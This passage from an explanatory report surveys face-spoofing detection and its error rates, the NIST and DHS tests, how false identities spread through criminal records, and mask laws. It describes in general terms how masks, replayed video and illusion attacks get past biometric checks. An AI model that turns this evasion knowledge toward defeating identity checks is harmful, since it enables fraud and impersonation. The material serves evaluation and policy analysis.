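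*Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) explains that little light passes through paper or mask material, so a fake gives a much noisier pulse signal than a real face. One of the methods it covers can detect a mask within a second. Pulse tests are attractive because they don't depend on how closely a mask resembles a face. They are weaker against replayed video, which may still contain traces of the recorded person's pulse. Head movement, bad light and poor video quality can also hide a genuine user's pulse.

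*Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (Speth, Vance and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can imitate a pulse on a 3D-printed mask. Pulse tests would also do little to detect an attacker wearing patterned eyeglasses or a forehead patch, because the attacker's bare cheeks have a real pulse.

### Depth, infrared and heat

Depth sensors can detect flat fakes. Some, like those in the phones that Kneron failed to fool, project a pattern of light onto the face. A light field camera records the direction of the incoming light, so software can refocus a single picture at different distances. Ramachandra and Busch report that the focus varies much more across a real face than across a printed photograph or a tablet. But depth alone is unlikely to reveal a sculpted mask, which has the depth of a face, or a cloth or nylon mask, which takes on the shape of the wearer's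 face.

Near-infrared cameras also work best on flat fakes. *What you can't see can help you*, a small pilot study by Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017), found that the face on a printed photograph or a tablet disappeared in near-infrared pictures, although some printed images do reflect infrared. Rigid masks were harder to detect than the researchers had expected. The painted eyebrows and moustache vanished, but simple measures of brightness and texture were still close to those of a real face. The camera measures depth from reflected infrared, so it uses a wavelength that skin and most other surfaces reflect strongly. The paper cites other research in which sensors that combined several infrared wavelengths reliably distinguished skin from other materials.

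They also tried a thermal camera on five people and six rigid masks, and the masks were clearly cooler than the faces. The forehead of a silicone mask, however, looked almost as warm as the wearer within about two and a half minutes of wear. They tested only one such mask, but the result supports the doubts about heat detection that Ramachandra and colleagues raised in their silicone mask study.

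These sensors suit passport gates better than online services, which often have only ordinary pictures from the applicant's phone.

### Why learned detectors fail on new attacks

Most recent detectors are neural networks. A developer trains one on thousands of pictures labelled genuine or fake. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, h, and calculates the probability p that the face is genuine:

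p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these weights, and usually many others inside the network, until genuine faces score high and fakes score low.

This procedure does not ensure that the network uses the difference between skin and paper. If all the fakes in the collection were photographed in one room, that room's lighting separates them from the real faces just as well. A detector that relies on the lighting will do very well on other pictures from the same collection but badly on pictures taken elsewhere. New kinds of fake cause a similar problem, because a network that relies on screen glare can miss a silicone mask. Single-image morph detectors can likewise miss morphs made with unfamiliar blending software.

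*MS-MFAD* (2026) notes that older neural detectors usually handle only certain kinds of attack. A service could run several specialised detectors side by side, but this takes more computing power and makes the system less reliable.

Researchers hoped that models already trained on huge collections of ordinary images would perform better. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) tested 32 such models in *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough*. They kept each model's original weights and used a method called LoRA to train only a small correction. For a layer with a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, the correction is the product of two narrow tables, so training sets 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

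The researchers used four public collections of genuine and fake faces. They trained each model on one collection at a time and tested it on all four. They measured error as the average of the share of attacks accepted (APCER) and the share of genuine faces rejected (BPCER), so random guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' average errors ranged from 0.3 to 5.2 per cent on new pictures from the collection used in training, and from 19.8 to 42.6 per cent on the other collections.

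All four collections contain mainly printed photographs and screens, so much of the failure came from differences in cameras and lighting rather than from new types of attack, such as silicone masks. The test was harsher than commercial practice in one respect, because a company can train its detector on many collections at once.

Lorenz and colleagues also asked nine models that process both images and text how likely each pictured face was to be genuine. Without special training, the models had average errors of 35.3 to 50 per cent. These were fairly small, openly available models, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

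Researchers disagree about how to improve detection. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) favours a model trained only on images, DINOv2 with Registers, because models that also process language need more computing power. Lorenz and colleagues tested that model and 31 others, and none had an average error below 19.8 per cent on unfamiliar collections.

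Other detectors do use language. FLIP, which Manasa and colleagues tried on nylon masks, links pictures to written descriptions of real and fake faces. Some later methods generate more fakes for training or try to represent unknown kinds of attack. *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) criticizes most of these methods for still depending on words and categories. It proposes using small visual traces shared by different kinds of fake.

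Researchers also keep finding new types of attack. In a laboratory test reported in *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used an optical illusion to get some images past face matching, PAD and morph detection, but they photographed faces on a laptop screen instead of live people.

### A thousand false alarms for 19 attacks

As with morphs at a border, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Suppose a service checks 100,000 people a day, of whom 20 are attackers, and its detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine users (its BPCER) and misses 5 per cent of attackers (its APCER). On an average day, it would flag about 1,000 genuine users and 19 attackers.

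| | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 99,980 genuine users | about 1,000 | about 98,980 |
| 20 attackers | 19 | 1 |

Only 19 of the 1,019 or so alarms are correct, or about one in 54. Spending five minutes on each alarm would take employees 85 hours a day.

A less strict setting might reduce the BPCER to 0.1 per cent and raise the APCER to 20 per cent. The detector would then stop only about 100 genuine users, but it would let four attackers through. The right setting depends on how much harm a successful attack does. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) suggests limiting false alarms at passport gates, where attacks may be rare, and missed attacks for access to bank accounts, where fraud is expensive.

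Most genuine users can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, only about ten of the 1,000 would fail again. In practice a dark room or an old phone may cause both failures, so the number would be higher.

### NIST's 2023 evaluation

In 2023, NIST tested 82 PAD algorithms from 45 developers, as Ngan and colleagues report. It ran them on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces, none of which the developers had seen. All 82 algorithms looked for impersonation, and 27 also looked for dodging, which NIST calls evasion.

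NIST used nine types of attack. It named only the types that several developers could detect well. It kept the others secret, partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to them. The table shows the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed when set to reject 1 per cent of genuine faces.

| Attack | Looking for impersonation | Looking for dodging |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
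| Photograph or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
| Secret type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Secret type 2 | Not tested | 12% |
| Secret type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Secret type 5 | Not tested | 0% |
| Secret type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Secret type 9 | Not tested | 5.2% |

These figures are better than a service can expect, because a service normally buys one product and the best algorithm varied from row to row. Only a small share of the 82 algorithms performed notably well. Developers could also have prepared for the secret attacks, because public sources had described all of them.

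The apparently excellent silicone result comes from 207 images, and Ngan and colleagues don't say how many different masks were used. Errors on photographs and screens rose for every algorithm when NIST cropped the pictures to remove the edges and the attacker's hands, so the software had evidently been using some information from outside the face.

The protective masks included patterned fabric ones, but none with facial features. The report doesn't say whether any of the secret attacks used a computed pattern. Detecting a covered face is useful at a passport gate, where an officer can ask the traveller to take the mask off. This is more reliable than digitally painting over the pattern. Detection is much less useful on a street where people may cover their faces for ordinary reasons.

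When NIST added together the scores from four of the more accurate algorithms, the total did better than the best single algorithm against every type of impersonation attack and most types of dodging, presumably because the algorithms made different mistakes. Many algorithms also did better with video than with a still picture, although NIST had only ten videos of silicone masks.

This test ran software on stored images. It did not cover special sensors, checks that ask the user to do something, or injection attacks.

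### Homeland Security's tests with volunteers

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested complete selfie checks as well as software. Its 2024 tests involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The department tested six active systems, which require the user to do something, and 15 passive ones.

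Two systems of each kind stopped every attack. Printed photographs and screens are the oldest and simplest attacks. The median system missed 2 per cent of them, but one missed 88 per cent.

The median active system accepted genuine users 85 per cent of the time, and the worst only 41 per cent. The active systems wrongly rejected 9 per cent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent of those aged 46 and over, which would be a problem for a pension service, since most of its users are older. The median passive system accepted every genuine user, but the worst accepted only 62 per cent.

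The department repeated the exercise in 2025 with six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes PAD as better than the technology for checking identity documents but far worse than face matching. Eight of the 12 passive systems met the department's minimum standard for accepting genuine users, but only one met the standard for stopping attacks. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7 per cent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine users.

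Only one active system, from Idemia Public Security, met every minimum standard, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*. It missed 3.3 per cent of attacks and rejected 4.8 per cent of genuine users. Another active system stopped every attack but rejected 6 per cent of genuine users, just over the 5 per cent limit.

At 100,000 checks a day, Paravision's system would stop fewer than 500 genuine users, and Idemia's would stop about 4,800. With 20 attackers a day, either system would miss less than one on average. The other 11 passive systems all fell short on security, so the results don't show that passive systems are generally better.

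### Dark rooms and unsupervised phones

Good light and staff supervision had helped the passive systems in 2024. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how passive systems performed without them. In the study, a joint project of a private laboratory and the department, 634 volunteers took selfies on three models of phone.

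About half of the volunteers were photographed under staff guidance, in both office light and near darkness. All of them also used an app that took the picture automatically, in bright but warmer light. The researchers then ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems, eight of which were already in use. The table shows the share of genuine users each system rejected on its worst phone. The vendors had aimed for 1 per cent.

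| System | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Seven systems stayed below the department's 3 per cent limit in office light, four did so with automatic capture, and only system G did so in low light. Rejection rates also varied by phone. In low light, system C rejected 66 per cent of users on an iPhone 14 but 4 per cent on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

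Howard and colleagues estimate that a typical system that rejects 1.4 per cent of people in office light would reject 2.8 per cent with automatic capture and 5.4 per cent in low light. Automation may not explain all of the rise from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent, because the colour and direction of the light also changed.

The study included no attacks, so a detector that accepted everything would have had a perfect score. The table therefore can't show whether system G is good at detecting attacks or just rarely rejects anything.

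### What a certificate proves

Many vendors advertise that a laboratory has tested their product to ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard that sets out how to test a detector and which error rates to report. A certificate shows only that the laboratory followed the procedure and that the product met the laboratory's requirements for the attacks tested, so the product may still fail against a new kind of mask or in a dark room.

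The number of attempts also matters. If a laboratory makes 150 independent attempts with one type of attack and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Attempts with the same few masks aren't independent, so the uncertainty is greater.

Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* argues that tests by laboratories such as iBeta establish a basic level of capability, while Homeland Security also publishes each system's error rates from its tests. Paravision did well in the government test, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its point about error rates is sound because a buyer can't calculate the rate of false alarms or missed attacks from a pass alone. The government publishes its results under code names, so Paravision advises customers to ask vendors whether they took part and under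 which name.

Howard and colleagues add that developers can train their products on the public collections of fake faces. A product may therefore do better on those pictures than on new ones, so testers need pictures that the developers have never had.

### Injection tests and the European deadline

The government tests and PAD certificates cover fakes shown to a camera, but laboratories have begun to test products against a standard for injection attacks. In October, Burt (2026) reported in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* that Idemia Public Security's product had blocked every attack in such a test and that few vendors had confirmed compliance with the standard. As with masks, the value of a perfect score depends on the number and variety of attacks tried.

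European qualified trust service providers, such as companies authorised to issue digital certificates, must meet new testing rules by the end of 2026, according to Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*. The rules come from the European standards body ETSI and cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the accuracy of the face matcher. A test limited to masks and photographs would not have covered the face-changing software in the Spanish certificate case.

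## What a false identity does to criminal records

A fake face that gets past a detector fools one system once. If police then enter the wrong identity in a criminal record, the error can spread much further, because officers elsewhere act on the record without seeing the picture that started the case.

In the United States, a face match alone cannot create an FBI record. The only biometric that can is a set of ten fingerprints, according to the *Biometric Technology Report* (2024) by the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Fingerprints are very good at preventing some identity errors but don't prevent others.

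### Where fingerprints help

If a wanted person evades a camera, the warrant stays open and nobody else is blamed. The FBI keeps unidentified fingerprints from crime scenes and can compare them with newly submitted prints. A robber whose mask defeated every camera may still be identified if he left fingerprints on the counter and police arrest him years later for something else, though a fingerprint examiner has to confirm the match.

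Innocent people routinely appear on candidate lists. The FBI's system does not keep the probe image after a search, and appearing on a list does not create an FBI record. The harm starts when police arrest an innocent person from the list. Officers take her fingerprints in custody and correctly establish who she is, but this doesn't clear her, because nobody had her name wrong. To find out whether she committed the crime, police need an alibi, or fingerprints or DNA that the offender left at the scene.

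Her arrest can then enter the FBI's criminal history file even though she did nothing. The file covers arrests, charges and their outcomes, including acquittals. Agencies submit this information voluntarily, so an arrest may stay on file without a note that prosecutors dropped the case.

Fingerprints work much better against an offender who gives someone else's name. If police have fingerprinted him before, a fingerprint search brings up his earlier record and the name on it. If this is his first arrest, the search finds nothing, and the FBI opens a new record that combines his fingerprints with the victim's name. Anyone who later checks the victim by name may find that record. A fingerprint comparison would show that it belongs to another person, but many checks don't include one.

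Police can also easily expose a person with several identities if they have taken fingerprints under each name and stored them in the same system. A fingerprint search fails when the records are in different countries, or when an office issued the identity without comparing fingerprints, as with the Bosnian passports that criminals obtained in stolen names. A face search may then be the best way to find the duplicate identities.

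### What the databases hold

At the end of 2023 the FBI's fingerprint system, Next Generation Identification, held about 158 million identities, including those of people fingerprinted for jobs or immigration. The face search covers far fewer people. According to FBI conference slides, it contained more than 65 million criminal photographs in July 2023, and the photo system included more than 28 million people. Police cannot search the faces of people who are on file only for civil purposes.

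An offender whom police have never arrested is usually not in the gallery, but the search still returns 20 photographs by default, or any number from two to 50 that the police choose. DHS, DOJ and OSTP recommend that state and local agencies use systems with a minimum similarity threshold, which would allow a search to return no photographs.

Warrants are in a separate FBI database, the National Crime Information Center (NCIC). Officers search it by name and description, according to the FBI's *Privacy Act of 1974; Systems of Records* (2026). A warrant in the wrong name can therefore lead officers to an innocent person without another face match. The database may also include suspects and "subjects of interest" in active investigations, so a person can be listed without having been arrested.

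Other countries divide the work differently.

| System | What it holds | Who uses it | Check on a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI face search | Photographs that arrived with ten fingerprints | US police agencies, for investigations | Agencies must investigate further; candidates are only leads |
| UK Police National Database | Custody photographs and police intelligence | British police forces | An officer reviews the candidates |
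| Interpol face recognition | Images sent by member countries | Interpol staff, for member countries | Interpol specialists compare the faces by eye |
| Prüm II | No central gallery; it links national police databases | Police in EU countries, and Europol | Trained staff confirm a match before countries exchange personal details |
| ECRIS-TCN | Identities and fingerprints of non-EU citizens convicted in the EU, and which country holds the conviction | Mainly national criminal record authorities | Fingerprints; at first, face images only confirm an identity |
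| EU multiple-identity detector | Links between files in EU border, visa, asylum and police systems | Officials who handle those files | An official decides whether an unclear link is innocent or fraudulent |

*Representação Facial Humana*, an extract from the data protection assessment of Brazil's Polícia Federal, describes using face data to catch people with false documents and to identify offenders, missing people and the dead. It omits the size of the database and any rule for confirming a match. The stated legal basis is the article of Brazil's data protection law that leaves public security and criminal investigation to separate legislation.

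The FBI, British and Interpol face searches are in use. In 2025, the EU was still building Prüm II, ECRIS-TCN and the multiple-identity detector. The regulations behind these systems have been in force for years, but none can start operating until the European Commission sets a date.

An older EU system for exchanging criminal records covers EU citizens. When one EU country convicts a citizen of another, it sends the details to the person's home country, which stores them. A conviction under a stolen name can therefore end up in the criminal register of a country where the offender has never been.

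### How well people compare faces

Most of the face searches depend on a person to decide whether any of the candidates is the suspect. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people do this with real Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, commercial software picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant.

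Students gave the right answer for 45.1 per cent of the adult faces and 39 per cent of the children's. Someone who answered "not here" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Passport officers who used the software at work, with an average of eight years in the job, did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners scored 20 percentage points higher.

The test was hard because each adult's two photographs were almost ten years apart on average. But custody photographs can also be old, and pictures from a crime scene are usually much worse than passport photographs. Newer software finds the right person more often, but when that person isn't in the gallery, it probably also finds more convincing lookalikes, so the reviewer's job may not get easier.

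Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave the same kind of candidate list to seven "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional natural talent for recognizing faces. The super-recognizers scored 76 per cent, against 69 per cent for examiners and 46 per cent for students in earlier tests. With only seven of them, their lead over the examiners could easily be due to chance.

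The researchers also used an international proficiency test for forensic staff, which had 20 pairs of photographs. Participants rated how strongly each pair supported the conclusion that the photographs showed the same person or different people.

| Group | Number tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic laboratories, working as teams | 19 | 97.4% |
| Forensic examiners | 16 | 91.0% |
| Super-recognizers | 37 | 88.0% |
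| Open-source algorithms | 10 | 87.6% |
| Novices, most of them London police officers | 106 | 76.2% |

Accuracy here means the chance that a random pair of images of the same person gets a higher rating than a random pair of images of two different people. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The differences between examiners, super-recognizers and algorithms were not statistically significant, and the algorithms are now several years old.

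Super-recognizers were sometimes extremely confident that two different people were the same person, which is the error most likely to get an innocent person detained. The examiners never made that mistake with high confidence, and they called nearly 10 per cent of pairs inconclusive. They also spent an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, compared with 1.1 hours for the super-recognizers. Police forces have to give examiners time to be accurate, because in another test, examiners who saw each pair for only two seconds did no better than students.

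Even a good examiner will name innocent people if the suspect is often missing from the gallery. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the suspect is in the gallery for 300 of them. If the examiner finds the suspect in 70 per cent of those 300 searches and wrongly picks someone in 10 per cent of the other 700, she will name 210 offenders and 70 innocent people, so a quarter of her identifications will be wrong. These figures are invented, but the example shows why police need other evidence even after a skilled comparison.

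Combining judgements improves performance: NIST found that examiners did better when working with an algorithm, and the laboratory teams in the proficiency test outperformed every group of individuals.

None of these studies tested examiners on silicone masks or computed patterns. With a lifelike mask like the Ohio robber's, even a careful examiner can identify the wrong man. Fabric masks should give examiners less trouble, because they usually leave the ears bare. In *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (Yates, 2026), specialists strongly preferred to look at ears and often identified a face correctly from only one or two features. However, they chose between only two people, which is much easier than working through a list of 50.

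### Wrongful arrests after face matches

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) keeps the best-known list of people whom US police wrongly arrested after a face match. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, lists 14 people arrested between February 2019 and August 2025. The list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024, so at least 15 names are public.

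The true number is probably higher. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, refers to several wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, but the ACLU lists only one from that area. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* gives a total of 15, but its fifteenth is Robert Dillon, who is already among the ACLU's 14. Cases can take years to come out. An earlier ACLU page counted only seven, and some of the arrests the ACLU added later date from 2021. Nobody publishes how many searches US police make, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

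These arrests came from ordinary false matches and poor investigation. None of the accounts describes a mask, a morph or a computed pattern. In many cases, police could easily have discovered the mistake.

| Person | Arrest | What pointed to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | Fingerprints and DNA, but police didn't wait for the results |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit, 2019 | His arms were covered in tattoos |
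| Kimberlee Williams | Oklahoma, 2021 | She was in Oklahoma during the crimes in Maryland |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit, 2023 | She was eight months pregnant |
| Robert Dillon | Florida, 2024 | He lived more than 300 miles away |
| Trevis Williams | New York, 2025 | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

In Dillon's case the software gave a similarity score of 93 per cent, which is easy to mistake for a 93 per cent chance that he was the offender. Many strangers in a large gallery may also get a high score. Biometric Update reports that a search of number plate scans did not find his car near the crime. A restaurant employee picked his photograph from a line-up and told police that he was a regular customer.

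The employee's choice wasn't independent evidence, because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the video. Anyone who remembered that man would be likely to choose Dillon over the other photographs in the line-up. Yu and Wessler trace at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. The Ohio witnesses made a similar mistake without any software in 2010, when they picked out an innocent man who looked like a robber's mask.

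The case of Kimberlee Williams shows how the warning attached to a face match can be lost as the match passes between agencies. Someone had impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security camera picture to an email list for police and private investigators. A member ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph.

The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition, but didn't say who had run the search. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the woman as a suspect in the first county's case. They could easily have mistaken one unverified search for a separate identification. Officers compared the pictures, thought they looked alike and obtained warrants.

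Williams learned of the warrants in June 2021, when guards checked her identity at the gate of a military base in Oklahoma. The error was already recorded under her name, so the guards could find the warrants without facial recognition. She spent six months in jail in two states and lost her job.

Angela Lipps of Tennessee also spent six months in jail, on a warrant from North Dakota, about a thousand miles away. She is now suing, and her complaint alleges that police treated a facial recognition match as enough for an arrest without other evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

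Many police forces already forbid this. The complaint in Osorio's case describes such a rule at the department that arrested him. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely ignoring these rules. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which wants to ban police face recognition, but the court cases support that finding.

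In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to continue. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as ruling out arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, for now, to give the detective the immunity that often protects US officials from such claims. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

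### When the thief has the better documents

Identity theft can put a false name on a criminal record even when no face recognition is involved. In 2024, federal prosecutors in Iowa described an extreme case in which Matthew Keirans, a hospital computer administrator, had lived for about three decades as William Woods, a former coworker. In 2019 the real Woods told a bank in Los Angeles that someone was running up debts in his name. The bank phoned Keirans, who answered the security questions correctly, and police arrested Woods.

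Woods spent 428 days in jail and 147 days in a mental hospital, and a California court convicted him under Keirans's name. A detective at the University of Iowa later established Woods's identity by comparing his DNA with his father's, and Keirans pleaded guilty.

Fingerprints can link a person to an earlier set of prints, but they don't identify the person by name. The name comes from documents and from what people say, and in this case both supported Keirans. DNA helped because a relative with a known identity was available for comparison.

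### A false name crosses a border

The following case is invented, but the US part follows the data flows that DHS, DOJ and OSTP describe. Police in Ohio arrest Karl for stealing a car. They have never fingerprinted him, and he gives the name and birth date of Rui, a Portuguese man whose passport he has stolen. The FBI finds no earlier record, so it opens one with Karl's fingerprints and Rui's name.

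The FBI's system then automatically sends the fingerprints to IDENT, the identity database of the Department of Homeland Security. Karl once entered the country under his real name, so IDENT finds him and returns that name with his photograph. This reply is the best chance to stop the error, but police see it only if their state has installed a program to receive it, and in this case it hasn't. IDENT adds the arrest, with Rui's name, to Karl's file.

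Karl gets bail and disappears. A court issues a warrant for Rui, and police enter it in the NCIC. US authorities also ask Portugal to help find him. A year later Rui flies to New York, where a name check finds the warrant and officers detain him. An officer compares his fingerprints with those taken at Karl's arrest, and they don't match.

The Ohio police now correct the case, but Rui's name is in at least seven places.

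| Copy | What probably happens to it |
|---|---|
| Ohio police file | Police add Karl's real name and mark Rui's as stolen |
| FBI fingerprint record | It stays, because the arrest was Karl's; the FBI changes the name when Ohio reports the correction |
| NCIC warrant | Police cancel it and issue a new one for Karl |
| NCIC transaction log | It keeps the original entry, the searches and the cancellation |
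| IDENT | A deletion message or monthly update should remove the old warrant; Rui's name may remain in Karl's file |
| Case files at immigration or border agencies | Any copy of the criminal history may remain until the agency corrects it |
| Portuguese police file | It remains until someone tells the Portuguese police |

The transaction log is the only copy certain to survive, because the FBI keeps it for the life of the system. It is also one of the less dangerous copies, because it shows the cancellation along with the warrant. An uncorrected case file is more dangerous because it shows officers only the accusation.

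Police also have good reason to keep Rui's name as an alias, since Karl may use it again. The alias protects Rui only if the entry marks the name as stolen. Without that note, the next officer who searches for Rui will find Karl's record.

If a German court had convicted Karl under that name, the conviction would have gone to Portugal's criminal register. Germany would have to tell Portugal about any later correction, and Portugal would have to make the same change. Rui would be better protected than in the American case, but only once a German authority accepted that the conviction was in the wrong name.

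### Getting a record corrected

In the United States, the victim has to persuade the agency that created the record to correct it. Under the Justice Department's regulations, a person can challenge an FBI record through that agency or through the FBI, which forwards the challenge. The FBI changes its copy when the agency confirms the error. A victim with entries from three counties, like Kimberlee Williams, may therefore have to deal with three police forces.

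The federal Privacy Act normally gives people the right to ask an agency to amend its records. The FBI's *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2017) exempted the fingerprint system from parts of the act, on the ground that they could interfere with law enforcement and national security. The separate challenge procedure still applies, but it gives the victim less power over the FBI than the right to amendment would.

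Police can enter a victim of identity theft in a special NCIC file with a password. If an officer stops the victim under a warrant meant for someone else, the victim can give the officer that password. In California, a victim can also ask a court to declare that he did not commit the crime recorded in his name.

In the United Kingdom, the victim applies to the police force responsible for the record. The Data Protection Act 2018 gives people a right to have inaccurate police data corrected. Under a separate national procedure, someone without a conviction for the offence can ask a chief officer to delete the arrest record, fingerprints and DNA. Mistaken identity is one of the accepted grounds. Custody photographs have their own deletion rules, so when a person clears his arrest record, his photograph may stay in the gallery for later searches unless he also asks about it.

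If a British court has convicted an offender under the victim's name, the police can't simply delete the conviction. The victim has to get the court record corrected too.

A 2016 directive requires EU countries to give people a similar right to correct police data. A police force that corrects inaccurate data must tell the authority that supplied it and everyone the force passed it to, and those recipients must correct their own copies. If a force refuses to correct the data, the victim can complain to the national data protection authority. British law contains much the same duties to pass corrections on, because it is based on the same directive.

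On paper, these duties make the European system better suited to cases in which several forces hold copies, but they don't bind police in Ohio. Rui could ask the Portuguese police to correct their file, and they would have to tell the Americans, but only the American agencies could change their own records.

Until every agency has done so, his most useful protection may be a written statement from the Ohio police that his fingerprints do not match those of the man they arrested. An officer who finds an old copy of the warrant could check that in minutes.

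## Mask bans, fraud offences and police powers by country

Giving police another person's name is a crime almost everywhere, but it is usually legal to pull up a scarf to hide one's face from a police camera. In some places, however, wearing the scarf that way on a march could lead to a prison sentence.

Mask laws punish hiding the face, and fraud laws punish deceiving an identity check. Patterned glasses, stickers and make-up can fall outside both, because they are meant to confuse software while leaving the face visible to people. None of the mask and fraud laws compared here mentions computed patterns, and no reported court decision appears to have dealt with one.

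### Where covering the face is an offence

France has the broadest ban. A 2010 law, in force since April 2011, forbids wearing clothing meant to hide the face anywhere in public, and it mainly affects Muslim women who wear full-face veils. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the law in S.A.S. v. France (2014), accepting the French government's argument that showing one's face is part of living together in society. The court did not accept security as a justification, because it held that a blanket ban on that ground would require a general threat to public safety. But in 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee found that France had violated the religious freedom of two women convicted under the law.

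In 2019, during the "yellow vest" demonstrations, France made hiding the face at a disorderly protest a much more serious offence. Hong Kong's government used emergency powers that October to ban masks at public gatherings. A court struck the regulation down within weeks. In 2020 the Court of Appeal restored it for unauthorised gatherings, and the Court of Final Appeal restored it for lawful ones too, reasoning that masks had emboldened people to turn peaceful marches violent. The ban was still in force when the city ended its pandemic mask mandate in March 2023.

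England and Wales followed on 29 June 2026. Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a police inspector can designate an area for up to 24 hours if they reasonably believe that a protest there is likely to involve offences and that a designation would help to prevent them. A superintendent can add another 24 hours. Anyone in a designated area who wears something that conceals their identity commits an offence.

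Under a 1994 law, police could already order people in a designated area to remove a disguise. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a loophole in which someone could obey, walk to another part of the crowd and cover up again. *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* (Whetton, 2025) describes the police argument that officers there couldn't tell who had already received the order. The new offence doesn't require police to give an order first.

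Lord Strasburger raised the concern in the House of Lords that a person could commit the offence without knowing that it applied, and the minister answered that police would have to give notice, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The final Act requires police to take all reasonable steps to tell the public, but someone who misses the announcement can still be guilty.

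The table compares these laws with a recent American one.

| Law | Where it applies | Exemptions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2010 | All public places | Coverings the law requires or allows, health, work, sport, festivals, artistic and traditional events | €150 fine, a citizenship course, or both |
| France, 2019 | In or right beside a protest with actual or likely disorder | Any legitimate reason | One year in prison and €15,000 |
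| Hong Kong, 2019 | Unlawful and unauthorised assemblies, and lawful public meetings and marches | Any reasonable excuse, such as work, religion or an existing health condition | One year in prison and HK$25,000 |
| England and Wales, 2026 | Areas that police designate around a protest | Health, religious observance, work | One month in prison, £1,000, or both |
| Nassau County, New York, 2024 | Public places, if the wearer means to hide their identity | Health, safety, religion, culture, holiday celebrations | One year in jail, $1,000, or both |

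No law in the table lists avoiding surveillance as an exemption. A protester could argue that it is a legitimate reason in France or a reasonable excuse in Hong Kong, though a court might well reject this. English law allows only the defences it lists, so a protester who covers her face only to avoid face recognition has no defence. English law is stricter than Hong Kong's on this point, although its penalty is much lower and it applies only in areas police have designated.

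The English exemptions are also weaker than the factsheet suggests. It says that people who cover their faces for religious, health or work purposes will not be criminalised. Liberty's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that the defence helps only after an arrest. The Act requires the defendant to prove it, so police could arrest a woman in a medical mask and leave her to explain her health at the station or in court.

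The United States has no general federal mask ban. Many state laws date from the mid-twentieth century, when legislators wanted to unmask the Ku Klux Klan, and courts have disagreed about them. A California court struck down the state's law in 1978, in a case about masked opponents of the Shah of Iran who feared reprisals. Georgia's Supreme Court upheld its state's law in 1990, but limited it to people who mean to hide their identity and who know, or should know, that the mask will intimidate others.

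New York State repealed its mask ban in 2020, when health officials wanted everyone to wear a mask. Nassau County, on Long Island, passed its own ban in 2024, after protests over the war in Gaza. North Carolina tightened its law the same year. People there may still wear a medical mask to avoid spreading disease, but they must remove it if a police officer asks.

### Patterns that leave the face visible

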